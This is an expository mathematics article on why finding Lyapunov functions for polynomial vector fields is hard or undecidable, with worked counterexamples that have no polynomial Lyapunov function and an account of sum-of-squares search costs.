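# The computational hardness and undecidability of finding Lyapunov functions

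## Stability, Lyapunov functions and what it means to compute one

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every trajectory of a dynamical system until the system reaches its resting state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in his 1892 doctoral dissertation, and control engineers still use it to prove that a machine will settle after a disturbance. The motivating example is the energy of a swinging pendulum. Friction reduces this energy, which cannot fall for ever, so the pendulum eventually hangs still.

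Proving stability this way is easy once we have a suitable Lyapunov function, but there is no general method for finding one. How hard it is to find one, and in what sense, depends on several concepts that are easily confused, so we define them first.

### Stability

A vector field is a rule f that gives the direction and speed of motion at each state x, so the state changes according to dx/dt = f(x). The state is a list of n real numbers, and n is the dimension of the system. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given starting point. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. Any equilibrium can be moved to the origin by shifting coordinates, so from here on the equilibrium is the origin. A vector field is polynomial if each component of f is a polynomial in the coordinates of x, and its degree is the highest degree of any component.

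The origin is *Lyapunov stable* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it for all later time. It is *locally asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every trajectory that starts within some fixed distance of the origin converges to it. It is *globally asymptotically stable* (GAS) if it is Lyapunov stable and every trajectory converges to it.

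Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, illustrate the differences with three fields in the plane, with state (x, y) and r² = x² + y². Under dx/dt = r²(−x/4 − y), dy/dt = r²(x − y/4), every trajectory spirals into the origin, which is globally asymptotically stable (GAS). Removing the two inward terms gives dx/dt = −r²y, dy/dt = r²x, whose trajectories are circles. A trajectory that starts close to the origin stays close but does not converge to it, so the origin is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Under dx/dt = r²x, dy/dt = −r²y, every trajectory that starts off the vertical axis escapes to infinity, however close to the origin it starts, so the origin is unstable.

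The definition of GAS requires both stability and global attraction, because global attraction does not imply stability. In some systems every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, but some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it first move a fixed distance away.

### Why a falling quantity proves convergence

The obvious way to test for stability is to solve the equation and look at the solutions, but nonlinear equations rarely have solutions that anyone can write down. Lyapunov's second method, as textbooks call it, goes around this. Take a differentiable function V that is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. By the chain rule its rate of change along a trajectory is

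dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x),

the sum of the partial derivatives of V, each multiplied by the matching component of f. The right-hand side contains the state and the field and no solution. If it is negative at every state other than the origin, V is a *Lyapunov function*. To prove global stability V must also be radially unbounded, which means that it grows without limit as the state moves away from the origin in any direction.

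To prove that this suffices, let V₀ be the initial value of V. Since V never rises, the trajectory stays in the region where V is at most V₀, which is bounded because V is radially unbounded. V falls and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were positive. Then the trajectory would stay where V lies between L and V₀, a closed and bounded region that excludes the origin. The function dV/dt is continuous and negative on this region, so it is at most −m for some m > 0. After a time longer than V₀/m, V would be negative, which is impossible. So L is zero, and the trajectory approaches the origin, the only state where V is zero.

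Lyapunov stability follows by a similar argument. V has a positive minimum on the sphere of radius ε, and V does not increase along trajectories, so a trajectory that starts inside the sphere with V below that minimum can never reach the sphere. Radial unboundedness matters only for the global claim. Without it, a trajectory could go to infinity while V keeps decreasing but stays positive.

A formula for V is therefore a *certificate*, a finite object that, if correct, proves the system is stable. Checking it means verifying two inequalities, which doesn't require knowing how V was found.

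### A linear example

Take the system

dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y.

The first guess for V is the squared distance from the origin, x² + y². Its rate of change is −2x² + 8xy − 2y², which equals +4 at the point (1, 1), so it is not a Lyapunov function for this system. On the trajectory from that point, the squared distance climbs from 2 to about 3.8 before it starts to fall. The system is still stable, because its solutions are y = y₀e^(−t) and x = (x₀ + 4y₀t)e^(−t), and e^(−t) shrinks faster than t grows.

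A general quadratic function V = ax² + 2bxy + cy² has the rate of change

dV/dt = −2ax² + (8a − 4b)xy + (8b − 2c)y².

Now require that this equal −x² − y². Comparing coefficients gives 2a = 1, 8a = 4b and 2c − 8b = 1, so a = 1/2, b = 1 and c = 9/2, and

V = x²/2 + 2xy + 9y²/2.

Written as ½(x + 2y)² + (5/2)y², the same function is clearly positive away from the origin. On the trajectory from (1, 1), it starts at 7 and has dropped to about 4.8 by the time the squared distance from the origin peaks. The function x² + 5y² also works, since its rate of change, −2x² + 8xy − 10y², is negative everywhere except at the origin. A stable system has many Lyapunov functions, and its trajectories do not determine a particular one.

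In matrix notation, the system is dx/dt = Ax, where x is now the whole state, and the candidate is V = xᵀPx for a symmetric matrix P. The three equations above become the *Lyapunov equation* AᵀP + PA = −I, where I is the identity matrix. Lyapunov proved that this works for every stable linear system. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) states the theorem in modern terms. The equation has a positive definite solution P (one with xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x) exactly when the system is asymptotically stable, and the same is true with any positive definite matrix in place of I.

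For a stable linear system, xᵀPx is the integral over all future time of the squared distance from the origin along the trajectory that starts at x. The integral is finite because trajectories shrink exponentially, and it is quadratic in x because solutions of a linear system depend linearly on their starting point. It decreases at the rate |x|² because, as the state moves along the trajectory, the integral no longer includes the part already travelled. In the example, the integral from (1, 1) is that of (2 + 8t + 16t²)e^(−2t) from t = 0 to ∞, which is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, the value of V found above.

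We can find P without calculating that integral, because the Lyapunov equation is a set of linear equations in the n(n + 1)/2 entries of P. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) give the test as an algorithm in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*. It solves for P and answers "yes" if a solution exists and is positive definite, and "no" otherwise. The signs of n determinants show whether P is positive definite. The algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input.

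For nonlinear systems, the *converse theorems* also define V by an integral, but the shortcut for computing it is no longer available. Kurzweil and Massera showed in the mid-1950s, as Kellett recounts, that every asymptotically stable system has a smooth Lyapunov function. Their constructions integrate a function of the distance to the equilibrium along the entire future trajectory, so writing V down requires the solutions that Lyapunov's method avoids.

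### Four questions that come apart

For linear systems one computation settles everything. For polynomial systems at least four questions separate.

*Is the system stable?* This concerns the trajectories alone, and it has an answer whether or not anybody can prove it.

One problem is to decide whether a system has a Lyapunov function V of a given form, such as a polynomial of degree four. A system that has none may still be stable. In the linear example, the origin is stable although no multiple of x² + y² is a Lyapunov function.

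Knowing that a suitable certificate V exists does not give a method for finding it, and even if a method exists, it may take impossibly long.

If the vector field and V are polynomials, checking a proposed V means verifying two polynomial inequalities. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is nonnegative is already NP-hard, a term explained below. Practitioners usually test a stronger but easier condition instead, which requires V and −dV/dt each to be a *sum of squares* (SOS), that is, a sum of squared polynomials, like ½(x + 2y)² + (5/2)y² above. A semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers handle efficiently, can search for the coefficients of V and the squares at the same time. The search can miss a valid V because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

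Ahmadi and Parrilo also warn against confusing two kinds of negative result. A proof that deciding stability is hard applies to every algorithm, including those that don't use Lyapunov functions, but it usually guarantees hard instances only as the number of variables grows and may not identify a specific one. A proof that some stable system has no polynomial Lyapunov function does not rule out other methods, but it can include an explicit example in two variables.

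### Hard problems and undecidable ones

A decision problem is a class of inputs together with a yes-or-no question about each. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains those whose yes answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, the subset sum problem asks whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. A selection that does so is a proof that can be checked by adding its numbers, though finding one may take a long time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

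A *reduction* is a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the yes-or-no answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, any method for B yields a method for A, so the hardness of A carries over to B. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it by a translation computable in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem correctly on every input.

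A *strongly NP-hard* problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. Subset sum, by contrast, is NP-hard only because its numbers may be very long. When they are small, a table of all reachable totals solves it quickly. Ahmadi (2011) explains in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* that, for vector fields in n variables, "small" means coefficients of roughly log n bits. If a problem about these vector fields is strongly NP-hard, its difficulty therefore doesn't come from high-precision coefficients.

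An NP-hard problem may still have an algorithm that always gives the right answer, given enough time, but an *undecidable* problem has no such algorithm. Undecidability is a property of a class of inputs, not of a single input. Any particular vector field is either stable or not, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer for it. If stability is undecidable for a class of vector fields, no single program gives the correct answer for every field in the class.

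The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which *Undecidable problems* (2012) describes as the problem of writing a debugger that reads any program and determines whether it ever stops. No such debugger exists. If one did, one could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program p, checks whether p halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if p halts and stopping if p does not. When run on its own text, D would then halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

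Running a program eventually confirms that it halts, if it does, but never confirms that it runs forever. The halting problem is therefore *recursively enumerable*, meaning that some algorithm confirms every yes instance but may run forever on a no instance. If one algorithm could confirm all the yes instances of a problem and another all the no instances, running both side by side would decide the problem, so an undecidable problem lacks at least one of these algorithms. The halting problem lacks the second. If a reduction turns halting programs into stable systems and all others into unstable ones, then no algorithm can confirm instability in every case.

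The main tool for positive results is *quantifier elimination*, an algorithm by the logician Alfred Tarski. It decides any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, the words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over the real numbers. It works by replacing a statement that has quantifiers with an equivalent one that has none. For example, "there exists a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0.

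For a given polynomial vector field and a fixed degree of V, "there exist coefficients for which V is positive and dV/dt is negative at every state except the origin" is a first-order statement about real numbers, so Tarski's algorithm can decide whether it is true. The algorithm can thus check whether a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree two exists, then four, then six. (It cannot directly decide stability itself, because the definition refers to trajectories, which polynomial inequalities cannot in general describe.) The search over degrees stops if the system has a polynomial Lyapunov function and otherwise runs forever. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that if every stable polynomial system had a polynomial Lyapunov function, with a bound on its degree that could be computed in advance, the search could stop at that bound and stability would be decidable. No such guarantee is therefore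 possible for a class of systems whose stability is undecidable.

### Homogeneous fields and Arnold's question

Many of the hardness results concern homogeneous vector fields. A vector field f is *homogeneous* of degree d if f(cx) = c^d f(x) for every positive number c. For polynomials, this means that every term has total degree d. Linear fields are homogeneous of degree one, and the three planar fields of Shevchenko, Liu and Liu are homogeneous of degree three.

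If x(t) is a trajectory of a homogeneous vector field of degree d, then so is c·x(c^(d−1)t) for every c > 0. A trajectory that starts far from the origin is therefore a scaled copy of one that starts nearby, with time rescaled too. If all the nearby trajectories converge to the origin, so do the distant ones, and local and global asymptotic stability are equivalent. Without homogeneity they can differ. For example, under dx/dt = −x + x³, trajectories that start between −1 and 1 converge to the origin, but those that start above 1 go to infinity.

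If f is homogeneous of even degree d, the origin cannot be asymptotically stable. In this case f(−x) = f(x), so if x(t) is a trajectory that converges to the origin, then −x(−t) is also a trajectory, and it moves away from points arbitrarily close to the origin. After the linear case, the next degree worth studying is therefore three.

The usual linearization test also cannot decide the stability of a homogeneous cubic field. The test keeps only the first-degree terms of a field at the equilibrium and examines the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If all have negative real parts, the equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable, and if any has a positive real part, it is unstable. The test is inconclusive when some real parts are zero and none is positive. This is always the case for a homogeneous cubic field, which has no first-degree terms, so the matrix and all its eigenvalues are zero.

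The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Arnold spent several years on these undecided cases. In *Trivial problems* (1970), a talk given in 1969, he discussed the hypothesis that stability is "trivial", meaning that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in the Taylor coefficients of the field would settle it, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. Whether a function has a strict local minimum at a point is trivial in this sense, but Arnold's *Algebraic unsolvability of the problem of Lyapunov stability* (1970) soon showed that stability is not. The boundary between stable and unstable fields involves exponentials and logarithms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Algebraic decidability of local classification problems*, and no finite list of polynomial conditions can describe it. Il'yashenko's *Analytic unsolvability of the stability problem* (1976) extended the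 negative result from algebraic criteria to analytic ones.

Neither result rules out an algorithm, because a computer can work with exponentials and can branch and loop in ways that no fixed formula captures. So Arnold asked, in a 1976 list of open problems, whether an algorithm can decide if the equilibrium is stable for any vector field whose components are polynomials of a fixed degree with rational coefficients. Rational coefficients make the input finite, so a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can read it. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) notes that most if not all of the vector fields people analyse on computers have rational coefficients.

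Da Costa and Doria (1993), in *On Arnol'd's Hilbert symposium problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide stability when the vector field may contain elementary functions such as sines and exponentials, which left the polynomial case open. In a longer statement of the problem, Arnold hoped that an algorithm exists for polynomial fields of degree one and said that one exists in dimension one. He conjectured that none exists for some sufficiently high degree and dimension, "perhaps for dimension 3 and degree 3 or ...", and was less sure about dimension two. The conjecture remained open for decades, until Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, announced a proof for Lyapunov stability. Within weeks, Shevchenko and colleagues announced one for asymptotic stability. Both proofs apply in sufficiently high dimensions.

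## Stable polynomial systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function

Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, but some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. For these systems, a search through ever higher degrees never succeeds. In one example, trajectories travel so far from the equilibrium before returning that no polynomial can decrease along all of them. In others, the obstacle is near the equilibrium, where a Lyapunov function needs level sets (the curves on which it takes a fixed value) of a shape that no polynomial has.

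### Growth far from the equilibrium

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function*, gave an example with two variables and degree two:

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

Here y decays like e^(−t) regardless of x. Since dx/dt = x(y − 1), x moves away from zero while y > 1 and back toward zero once y < 1. A trajectory that starts high above the horizontal axis therefore travels a long way sideways before it turns back.

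The origin is nevertheless GAS. A Lyapunov function is V = log(1 + x²) + y², with the natural logarithm. It is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and radially unbounded, and its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²]/(1 + x²).

The bracket is a sum of squares that vanishes only at the origin, so V falls along every other trajectory.

To rule out polynomials, it is enough to compare two points on one trajectory. The equations have the explicit solution

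y(t) = y₀e^(−t), x(t) = x₀ exp(y₀ − y₀e^(−t) − t).

Start at (k, k) with k > 1. After a time log k, y has fallen to 1, and x equals k·exp(k − 1 − log k), which is e^(k−1). Any Lyapunov function V must therefore satisfy

V(e^(k−1), 1) < V(k, k) for every k > 1.

Suppose that V is a polynomial. Then the right-hand side is a polynomial in k. On the line y = 1, V is a polynomial in x that tends to infinity with x, because V is radially unbounded. The left-hand side therefore grows at least exponentially in k, and the inequality fails for large k.

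With k = 10, the trajectory goes from (10, 10) to about (8103, 1) in 2.3 units of time. The squared distance from the origin rises from 200 to about 66 million, while the logarithmic V falls from about 104.6 to 19. A polynomial V of higher degree can decrease from start to end for somewhat larger k, but any fixed degree fails once k is large enough. V(x, 1) grows at least as fast as x², because it stays positive for large x of either sign and so has even degree. Ignoring coefficients, a V of degree d can therefore decrease only if k^d exceeds e^(2(k−1)). This requires degree 8 at k = 10 and degree 43 at k = 100.

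This short version of the proof uses radial unboundedness. Ahmadi's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*, avoids this assumption by starting from (k, αk) for a positive constant α. The trajectory crosses the line y = α at x = e^(α(k−1)). A polynomial that depends on x can be constant in x on only finitely many such lines, so some choice of α gives the contradiction.

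This system has no Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials either. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) apply the same comparison to V = p/q in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*. Since V tends to infinity along the line y = α, p has a higher degree in x than q on that line. V at the far point therefore still grows exponentially in k, while V at the starting point is a ratio of two polynomials in k and grows at most polynomially.

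All of this concerns only global Lyapunov functions. Near the origin the product xy is negligible, and x² + y² has the rate of change −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative wherever y < 1 except at the origin. Peet showed, as Ahmadi notes, that more generally a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions if its trajectories near the equilibrium converge to it at least as fast as some decaying exponential. A polynomial Lyapunov function can therefore fail to exist locally only where convergence is slower than exponential.

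### Level sets that no polynomial has

An earlier example appears in Bacciotti and Rosier's book *Liapunov Functions and Stability in Control Theory*. It has two variables and degree five, and no polynomial Lyapunov function even in a small neighbourhood of the origin. Christian Ebenbauer told Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo about it after they had submitted their own example.

Bacciotti and Rosier's construction starts from the Lyapunov function and builds the field around it. Take a number λ > 0 and let

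V_λ = (x² + y²)(2x² + y²)^λ.

Up to the positive factor (2x² + y²)^(λ−1), the gradient of V_λ has the components

a = 4λx(x² + y²) + 2x(2x² + y²), b = 2λy(x² + y²) + 2y(2x² + y²).

The field is

dx/dt = −b − (x² + y²)a, dy/dt = a − (x² + y²)b.

The part (−b, a) is perpendicular to the gradient, so on its own it would move the state around a level set of V_λ. The part −(x² + y²)(a, b) points opposite to the gradient. Together they make V_λ decrease along trajectories everywhere except at the origin, which proves that the system is GAS.

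The rotating part has degree three and the inward part has degree five. Near the origin the inward part is much smaller, so trajectories wind around the origin on curves that almost close up. At distance r from the origin, one turn reduces the distance by a fraction of order r². A Lyapunov function has to decrease along these nearly closed curves, which almost completely determines the shape of its level sets. Close to the origin they must match those of V_λ.

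The proof makes this exact for all functions that are *analytic* at the origin, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near it, as every polynomial does. Suppose that an analytic function P is a Lyapunov function near the origin, and let P_k be the nonzero part of lowest degree in its series, a homogeneous polynomial of degree k. The lowest-degree part of dP/dt is ∇P_k · (−b, a). The other terms have higher degree and are negligible close to the origin, so this expression cannot be positive anywhere. P_k therefore never increases along the trajectories of the rotating part alone. Those trajectories are closed loops, the level sets of V_λ. Since P_k returns to its starting value after one loop, it must be constant on the loop.

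Each of these loops crosses every ray from the origin once. Two homogeneous functions of the same degree that are proportional on such a loop are proportional everywhere. V_λ is homogeneous of degree 2 + 2λ, so

P_k = c(x² + y²)^m (2x² + y²)^(λm), with m = k/(2 + 2λ),

for some nonzero constant c. Now set x = 1 and let y be a complex number. The left-hand side is a polynomial in y, and a polynomial vanishes at each of its zeros to a whole-number order. At y = √−1 the factor 1 + y² is zero and the factor 2 + y² equals 1, so the right-hand side vanishes to order m. If λ is irrational, so is m, and the two sides cannot be equal.

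The argument requires λ to be irrational. Replacing √2 by 1.4 in the field gives λ = 7/5, and the fifth power of V_λ is then (x² + y²)⁵(2x² + y²)⁷, a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 24. Ahmadi and Parrilo object that the example does not survive small perturbations. So it remained possible that every field with rational coefficients has a polynomial Lyapunov function near a stable equilibrium.

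*A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* closed this gap with a field of degree seven. Its authors, Ahmadi and El Khadir, kept the construction of Bacciotti and Rosier but began with a ratio of polynomials,

W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²).

The gradient of W is (a, b)/(x² + y²)², where now

a = 2x(x⁴ + 2x²y² − y⁴), b = 2y(−x⁴ + 2x²y² + y⁴),

and the field has the same form as before, dx/dt = −b − (x² + y²)a and dy/dt = a − (x² + y²)b. All its coefficients are integers. Along trajectories W changes at the rate −(a² + b²)/(x² + y²). To see that this is negative away from the origin, note that ya + xb = 8x³y³. If a and b are both zero, then x or y must be zero. But when y = 0, a = 2x⁵, and when x = 0, b = 2y⁵, so the other coordinate is zero too.

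The rotating part has degree five here and the inward part degree seven, and a turn at distance 0.01 from the origin shortens the distance by roughly a thousandth. The argument about closed loops applies unchanged and gives P_k = cW^(k/2) for the lowest-degree part of any analytic Lyapunov function. Squaring and multiplying out the denominator gives

(x² + y²)^k P_k² = c²(x⁴ + y⁴)^k.

Both sides are polynomials, so the identity also holds for complex x and y. At x = √−1, y = 1, the left-hand side is zero but the right-hand side is c²·2^k. This contradiction arises because the denominator of W vanishes at a complex point, where a polynomial must stay finite, and the argument requires no irrational number.

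### The conjecture about homogeneous fields

Neither mechanism works in a homogeneous field. Its trajectories look the same at every scale, so they cannot stretch more and more as the starting point moves outward. The two local examples need a lowest-degree part that only circulates and higher-degree terms that pull the state inward. A homogeneous field has no higher-degree terms, so its lowest-degree part is the whole field, which has no closed loops if it is stable.

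Ahmadi and Parrilo therefore conjectured that every GAS homogeneous polynomial field has a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function, a question Ahmadi had already raised in his thesis. The conjecture mattered in practice because they had proved that any homogeneous system with such a function also has one that an SOS search can find. If it had been true, an SOS search of high enough degree could have proved the stability of every stable homogeneous system.

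Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved it with a cubic field in the plane:

dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,

dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

No homogeneous counterexample can have lower dimension or degree. In one dimension, x² is a Lyapunov function for every stable homogeneous system. Every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and homogeneous vector fields of even degree are never asymptotically stable.

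The behaviour of the field is easier to see in polar coordinates, with r the distance from the origin and θ the angle. Direct expansion gives

dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r².

The state always turns anticlockwise, and whether it moves inward or outward depends only on its direction. Dividing one equation by the other removes time:

d(log r)/dθ = −1 + 5 cos 2θ, so log r = constant − θ + (5/2) sin 2θ.

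Over a full turn the sine term returns to its old value and θ increases by 2π, so r shrinks by a factor e^(−2π), or about 1/535. Within each turn, however, r rises and falls twice. It grows wherever cos 2θ is above 1/5, that is, within about 39 degrees of the horizontal axis on either side. While the state crosses this sector, log r rises by 2√6 − arccos(1/5) ≈ 3.53, so r grows about 34-fold. Over the next 102 degrees or so, r falls by a factor of about 790.

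The solution for log r shows what a Lyapunov function should look like. The quantity log r − (5/2) sin 2θ differs from −θ only by a constant, so it falls steadily. Doubling it and taking the exponential gives

H = r² exp(−5 sin 2θ) = (x² + y²) exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)),

with H = 0 at the origin. Its rate of change is

dH/dt = H·[2r²(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) − 10r² cos 2θ] = −2r²H,

which is negative away from the origin. H also lies between e^(−5)r² and e^5r², so it is positive and radially unbounded. It is continuously differentiable everywhere, including at the origin, so Lyapunov's theorem applies and the system is GAS.

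H has very lopsided level sets. Its values at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are equally far from the origin, are about 0.013 and 297. Any homogeneous Lyapunov function must decrease while the distance from the origin grows 34-fold, so each of its level sets must reach more than 34 times as far out at +39 degrees as at −39 degrees. The proof that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function turns this into a requirement on a single number.

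### The Fourier argument

Suppose that P is a homogeneous polynomial, positive away from the origin, that never rises along trajectories. This is a weaker demand than strict decrease. The degree of P is even, because a homogeneous polynomial of odd degree changes sign between (x, y) and (−x, −y). Call the degree 2N and let p(θ) be the values of P on the unit circle, so that P = r^(2N) p(θ). Then

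dP/dt = r^(2N+2) [p′(θ) + 2N(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)p(θ)].

Since this is never positive, dividing by the positive quantity 2N·p(θ)·r^(2N+2) shows that

w(θ) = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g(θ) ≥ 0, where g(θ) = p′(θ)/(2N·p(θ)).

The function g describes how steeply P varies with direction, relative to its degree.

Liu and Fitzsimmons look at the part of each function that oscillates twice per turn. For a function u of the angle, let û₂ be the average of u(θ)e^(−2iθ) over a full turn, its second Fourier coefficient. For cos 2θ this coefficient is 1/2, and for a constant it is 0. Taking the coefficients of both sides in the definition of w gives

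ŵ₂ = −5/2 − ĝ₂.

The average of g over a turn is zero, because g is the derivative of log p(θ)/(2N), which has the same value at the end of the turn as at the beginning. The average of cos 2θ is also zero, so the average of w is 1. The coefficient ŵ₂ is the average of w e^(−2iθ), and |w e^(−2iθ)| = w because w ≥ 0, so |ŵ₂| ≤ 1. Therefore |ĝ₂| is at least 5/2 − 1 = 3/2.

So far the argument has used only that P is homogeneous, positive and never increasing, and H also has these properties. For H, g is −5 cos 2θ, and its second coefficient is −5/2.

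For a polynomial, however, |ĝ₂| is always below 1. On the unit circle a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N is a combination of the waves e^(2ijθ) with j between −N and N. By the Fejér–Riesz theorem, a strictly positive combination of this kind is the squared absolute value of a polynomial Q evaluated at z = e^(2iθ), and one can choose Q so that

Q(z) = C(1 − α₁z)(1 − α₂z)…(1 − α_L z), with L ≤ N and every |α_j| < 1.

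Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since log(1 − αz) = −αz − α²z²/2 − …, the coefficient of e^(2iθ) in log p is −(α₁ + … + α_L). Differentiating multiplies it by 2i, and the definition of g divides it by 2N, so

ĝ₂ = −(i/N)(α₁ + … + α_L).

This is a sum of at most N numbers, each smaller than 1 in absolute value, divided by N, so |ĝ₂| < 1. Combining the two bounds gives

5/2 ≤ |ŵ₂| + |ĝ₂| < 1 + 1 = 2,

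which is impossible.

Raising the degree doesn't help, because each extra factor in Q comes with an equal increase in the divisor N, so the bound on ĝ₂ is the same for every degree. The example therefore differs from systems that have a polynomial Lyapunov function, but only one of very high degree.

The result extends from homogeneous polynomials to all analytic functions, and so to all polynomials, even if they only have to work near the origin. Suppose an analytic Lyapunov function exists, and let P_m be its lowest-degree nonzero homogeneous part. As in the earlier examples, P_m is nonnegative and never increases along trajectories. If P_m were zero at some point other than the origin, it would stay zero along the trajectory from that point, since it could neither increase nor become negative. That trajectory passes through every direction as it spirals inward, so by homogeneity P_m would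 be zero everywhere, but it is nonzero by definition. Hence P_m is positive away from the origin, which the Fourier argument rules out.

The system does have a smooth Lyapunov function, in keeping with the converse theorems. One example is exp(−1/H), set to 0 at the origin. All its derivatives vanish there, so its Taylor series at the origin has no nonzero terms and the argument about lowest-degree parts does not apply.

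### How fragile the example is, and how it was checked

Small changes to λ destroy Bacciotti and Rosier's example, so it matters whether the cubic field has the same weakness. Liu and Fitzsimmons study the family

dr/dt = r³(−a + b cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r²,

in which their field has a = 1 and b = 5. Every member with a > 0 is GAS, with the Lyapunov function r² exp(−b sin 2θ). The Fourier argument now requires |b|/2 < a + 1 for a homogeneous polynomial that never rises, so none exists when |b| ≥ 2(a + 1). For a = 1 this means that b can be any number from 4 upwards, rational or not, and small changes to a and b leave the counterexample intact. This robustness concerns two parameters, not arbitrary changes to all eight coefficients of a planar cubic field. When |b| < a, the distance itself always falls and x² + y² is a Lyapunov function. Between these ranges the theorem does not settle the matter.

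Liu and Fitzsimmons credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro with finding the counterexample and with first versions of the arguments, which they then verified independently. They also proved the whole main theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every logical step: global stability, the properties of H, and the absence of both homogeneous polynomial and local analytic Lyapunov functions. Any remaining error is most likely a mismatch between the formal statements and what Liu and Fitzsimmons meant by them. The polar form is short enough for a reader to check by hand.

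### A ratio of polynomials that works

Though no polynomial proves the stability of this field, a fairly simple ratio of polynomials does:

R = (x² + y²)·[(x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²)]⁵,

with R = 0 at the origin. In polar form the bracket is (1 − ½ sin 2θ)/(1 + ½ sin 2θ), which is close to exp(−sin 2θ), so R imitates H without the exponential. Liu and Fitzsimmons calculate that

(dR/dt)/R = −2(x⁶ + 7x⁴y² − 3x²y⁴ + y⁶)/[(x² − xy + y²)(x² + xy + y²)].

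The denominator is positive away from the origin. If y = 0, the numerator is x⁶. Otherwise, with t = x²/y², the numerator is y⁶(t³ + 7t² − 3t + 1). The quadratic 7t² − 3t + 1 is positive because its discriminant is −19, and t³ is nonnegative, so R decreases along every trajectory outside the origin.

Division allows R to have a large enough Fourier coefficient. In a polynomial, every additional factor raises the degree and so shrinks the contributions of the others. R is homogeneous of degree 2, so its g contains the factor 1/2 regardless of how many factors its numerator and denominator have. The fifth powers of the numerator and the denominator each contribute to the coefficient, and their contributions add up because the two quadratics are mirror images. The total is 10(2 − √3) ≈ 2.68 in absolute value, well above the 3/2 that a Lyapunov function for this field needs.

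Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved in 2018 that every stable homogeneous system has a rational Lyapunov function, and had asked whether a polynomial one always exists. This vector field has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so the answer is no.

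## How large a Lyapunov function may have to be

Even when a stable system has a polynomial Lyapunov function, the function may be too large to find. The number of coefficients to determine depends on the function's degree and its number of variables, and the required degree can be arbitrarily high even for cubic vector fields in the plane.

### The search and its cost

The SOS search fixes the degree of V, say at 2d, and treats its coefficients as unknowns. The coefficients of the rate of change ∇V · f then depend linearly on these unknowns.

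A polynomial h of degree 2k is a sum of squares if and only if h = mᵀQm, where m lists the monomials of degree at most k and Q is a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. For h = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ and m = (x², xy, y²), the term x²y² can come from xy times itself or from x² times y², so Q is not unique. If the entry of Q for x² and y² is q, the entry for xy with itself must be 1 − 2q, and Q is positive semidefinite for every q between −1 and 1/2. Choosing q = 0 gives x⁴ + (xy)² + y⁴, and q = 1/2 gives (x² + y²/2)² + ¾y⁴.

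A Lyapunov search needs one such matrix for V and another for −∇V · f. Matching coefficients gives linear equations that link the entries of the two matrices, and a semidefinite program looks for positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy them. For a linear field and a quadratic V, these equations are AᵀP + PA = −Q, the Lyapunov equation with Q in place of I. A sum of squares can be zero away from the origin, but Ahmadi and Parrilo note that the usual solvers, interior-point methods, generically return polynomials that are positive there.

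For a homogeneous cubic field in n variables, V can be homogeneous too. Its rate of change has degree 2d + 2, so the larger matrix has one row for each monomial of degree d + 1. The number of these is the binomial coefficient

C(n + d, d + 1) = (n + d)! / ((d + 1)! (n − 1)!).

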